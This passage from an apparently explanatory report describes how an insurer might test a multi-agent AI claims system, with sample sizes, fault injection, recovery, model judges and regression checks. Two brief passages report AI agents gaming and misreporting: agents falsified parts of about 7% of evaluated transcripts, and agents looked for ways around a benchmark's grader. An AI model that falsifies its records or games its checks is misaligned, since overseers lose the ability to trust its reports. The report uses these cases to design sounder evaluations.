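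The paper proposes this method but reports no experiments, so it does not show how many failures the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Contracts also work best for things a program can check, so they are little help with free-text summaries.

One of the proposed measures, Success@k, would suit the insurer badly because it counts a task as solved if any of *k* runs succeeds, while a policyholder gets only one run. If runs are independent, a system that is right 90% of the time would score 99.999% on Success@5 but get all five runs right only 59% of the time. The insurer needs what Reid and colleagues call reliability, meaning consistent success over repeated trials, rather than capability, meaning success under given conditions.

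### How many runs the insurer can afford

Suppose the system makes no wrong payment in 300 independent test runs. To find the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the evaluator solves

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

With an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, a system that handles 1,000 claims a day could still make ten wrong payments daily. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The runs also have to be independent and use claims that resemble live ones. Running one claim 300 times mostly shows how the system handles that claim.

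Testing how the system handles faults multiplies the number of runs. Suppose the evaluator considers five types of fault for each agent: no reply, a late reply, a wrong value, outdated information and a repeated message. A system of five agents then has 25 possible single faults. It also has 250 possible pairs of faults in different agents, because there are ten pairs of agents and 25 combinations of faults for each pair.

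| Faults in each run | Combinations | Runs at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 7,500 |
| Two, on different agents | 250 | 75,000 |
| Three, on different agents | 1,250 | 375,000 |

At a hypothetical price of $0.50 per run, testing the pairs would cost $37,500. If each run takes eleven minutes, as the ruined-floor claim did, the tests would take about two weeks with 40 runs in parallel. That may be feasible, but five minutes of human grading per run would add 6,250 hours of work.

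Software testers reduce the number of runs by putting a fault in every agent at once. Each run then contains ten pairs of faults, so 25 well-chosen runs can cover all 250. But if the document reader's fault stops the claim, the payment agent's fault never takes effect. Testing each pair only once will also miss most failures that happen only occasionally.

A reasonable compromise would be 300 runs for each single fault, ten for each pair, and 300 more for each of the ten pairs that could do the most damage, or 13,000 runs in total. Ten runs of a pair without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 26%, so the evaluator should report the other 240 pairs as lightly tested. She should choose the ten by possible loss as well as likelihood. For example, an outdated spending limit combined with a repeated payment instruction should get more runs than two late replies.

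### Testing recovery

The system has to keep a fault from causing harm and still finish the claim. To test this, the evaluator can crash the payment agent just after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent records it. When the agent restarts, it should check with the bank before doing anything else. If it relies on its own record, it will pay the customer twice.

She should also end an outage and watch what happens to the claims that piled up. If forty document readers all retry at once, they can overload a text-recognition service that has just come back. The test ends when the delayed claims are finished and the shared records are correct, which may be well after the service is running again.

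### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Task success | Claims with the right decision and amount by the deadline ÷ all claims run |
| Harmful actions | Runs with at least one harmful action ÷ all runs |
| Fault containment | Injected faults that cause no harmful action and leave no false entry in a shared record ÷ all injected faults |
| Recovery | Runs that reach the right outcome by the deadline after a fault ÷ all runs with a fault |
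| Trace completeness | Events that the trace records fully ÷ events that a separate recorder observed |

The insurer has to define "harmful" before testing. The definition should include wrong payments, disclosures of private data, and wrongful refusals. The evaluator should count a harmful action even if the system later reverses it, and should also add up the dollar amounts, since one $25,000 error may matter more than fifty small ones.

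Containment and recovery can differ widely. Suppose the fraud checker fails to reply in 300 runs. The system pays without a verdict in 15, reaches the right decision on time in 205 and leaves the claim waiting in 80. If the records stay correct, containment is 95% and recovery is 68.3%. A system that stopped every claim would contain every failure but recover from none. Paduraru and colleagues would also record how often a safeguard allows, rewrites or blocks an action, which helps distinguish repairs from refusals.

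To measure trace completeness, an evaluator needs a record that the agents can't change. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. For the claims system, the evaluator can compare the trace with the dummy bank's log and a copy of the network traffic.

### When a model grades the runs

An evaluator with thousands of runs to grade may use a language model as a judge. If the judge and the policy checker run on the same model, both may misread the same exclusion clause, and the judge will mark a wrong payment as correct. As with voting, using a model from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

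Suppose the system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims. Both judges below wrongly reject 18 of the 900 correct claims (2%).

| Judge | Wrong results it catches | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Makes different errors from the agents | 80 of 100 | 9.8% |
| Shares many errors with the agents | 40 of 100 | 5.8% |

The true error rate is 10% in both rows, so an insurer that moved its agents to the judge's model might see the reported error rate fall even though the agents were no more accurate.

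The evaluator can correct the estimate if people grade a random sample of the same runs:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the judge in the last row, this is (5.8% − 2%) ÷ (40% − 2%) = 10%. The sample has to contain enough wrong results to measure the catch rate, and the evaluator has to measure that rate again whenever the agents or the judge change.

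Scoring the system without a model as judge is better where possible. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov scored their agents against events whose outcomes were already known. The insurer can have a program compare the system's payments on old claims with the amounts experts settled on, and use a model to judge only the free-text explanations.

### Making the tests realistic

Test claims are usually tidier than real ones, and simulated people are more patient than real people. Testing with a simulated handler who answers every request within a second can't show what happens when a real handler has sixty requests waiting. The insurer should test approvals with actual handlers working at a realistic pace, and include a surge of claims like that after a storm.

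Agents may also respond to the test itself. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that the grader did not contain. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The insurer should include some claims that nobody could settle from the documents, and count "refer to a handler" as the right answer for them. Without that option, a test rewards agents for guessing or for looking for a way around the rules.

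### Joint tests and stand-ins

The evaluator can't inspect the fraud checker, but she can test it together with its seller or replace it with a simulated counterpart.

| | Joint test with the seller | Stand-in built by the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent under test | The real checker, in that day's version | A program that imitates its replies |
| Number of runs | Limited by the agreement | Thousands, at any time |
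| Faults | Those that occur naturally or that the seller agrees to cause | Any reply the evaluator chooses |
| Best use | Measuring how often the checker is wrong | Measuring what the other agents do when it is wrong |
| Main weakness | The seller may update the checker the next day | The real checker may behave differently |

The methods work best together. Suppose the real checker misses 8 of 100 forged invoices in a joint test. The evaluator then programs the stand-in to return "low risk" for those eight and runs each one 50 times. If the system pays in 360 of the 400 runs, the estimated share of forged claims that it pays is

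8% × 90% = 7.2%

She should use the eight invoices the checker missed, because forgeries that mislead one agent may also mislead the others. A random selection could make the system look safer than it is. With only 100 forgeries in the joint test, the checker's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%, so she should report a range rather than 7.2% alone.

If the insurer's agents deal with unknown agents on the open internet, the evaluator has no seller to arrange a joint test with. The evaluator can only test against stand-in agents, some of which should be hostile.

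### Testing again after a change

Paduraru and colleagues suggest storing every failure with its random seed, injected faults and tool replies so that testers can repeat it. They define the regression rate as the share of previously successful tasks that fail after a change.

Chance alone can produce regressions. If the system has a 95% chance of settling each of 400 claims correctly, about 380 will pass on the first run, and about 19 of those will fail when the same version runs again. The evaluator should therefore run the old version twice to measure this background rate, then compare the new version's regression rate with it.

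A new sentence in the orchestrator's prompt may not justify another 13,000 runs. After every change, the insurer could run the whole system on the stored failures and the fixed set of claims that it already reruns for the fraud checker. If the change affects a model, a permission or a connection, it should also repeat the relevant fault tests. It should repeat the full sequence at fixed intervals in case a supplier has changed something without announcing it.
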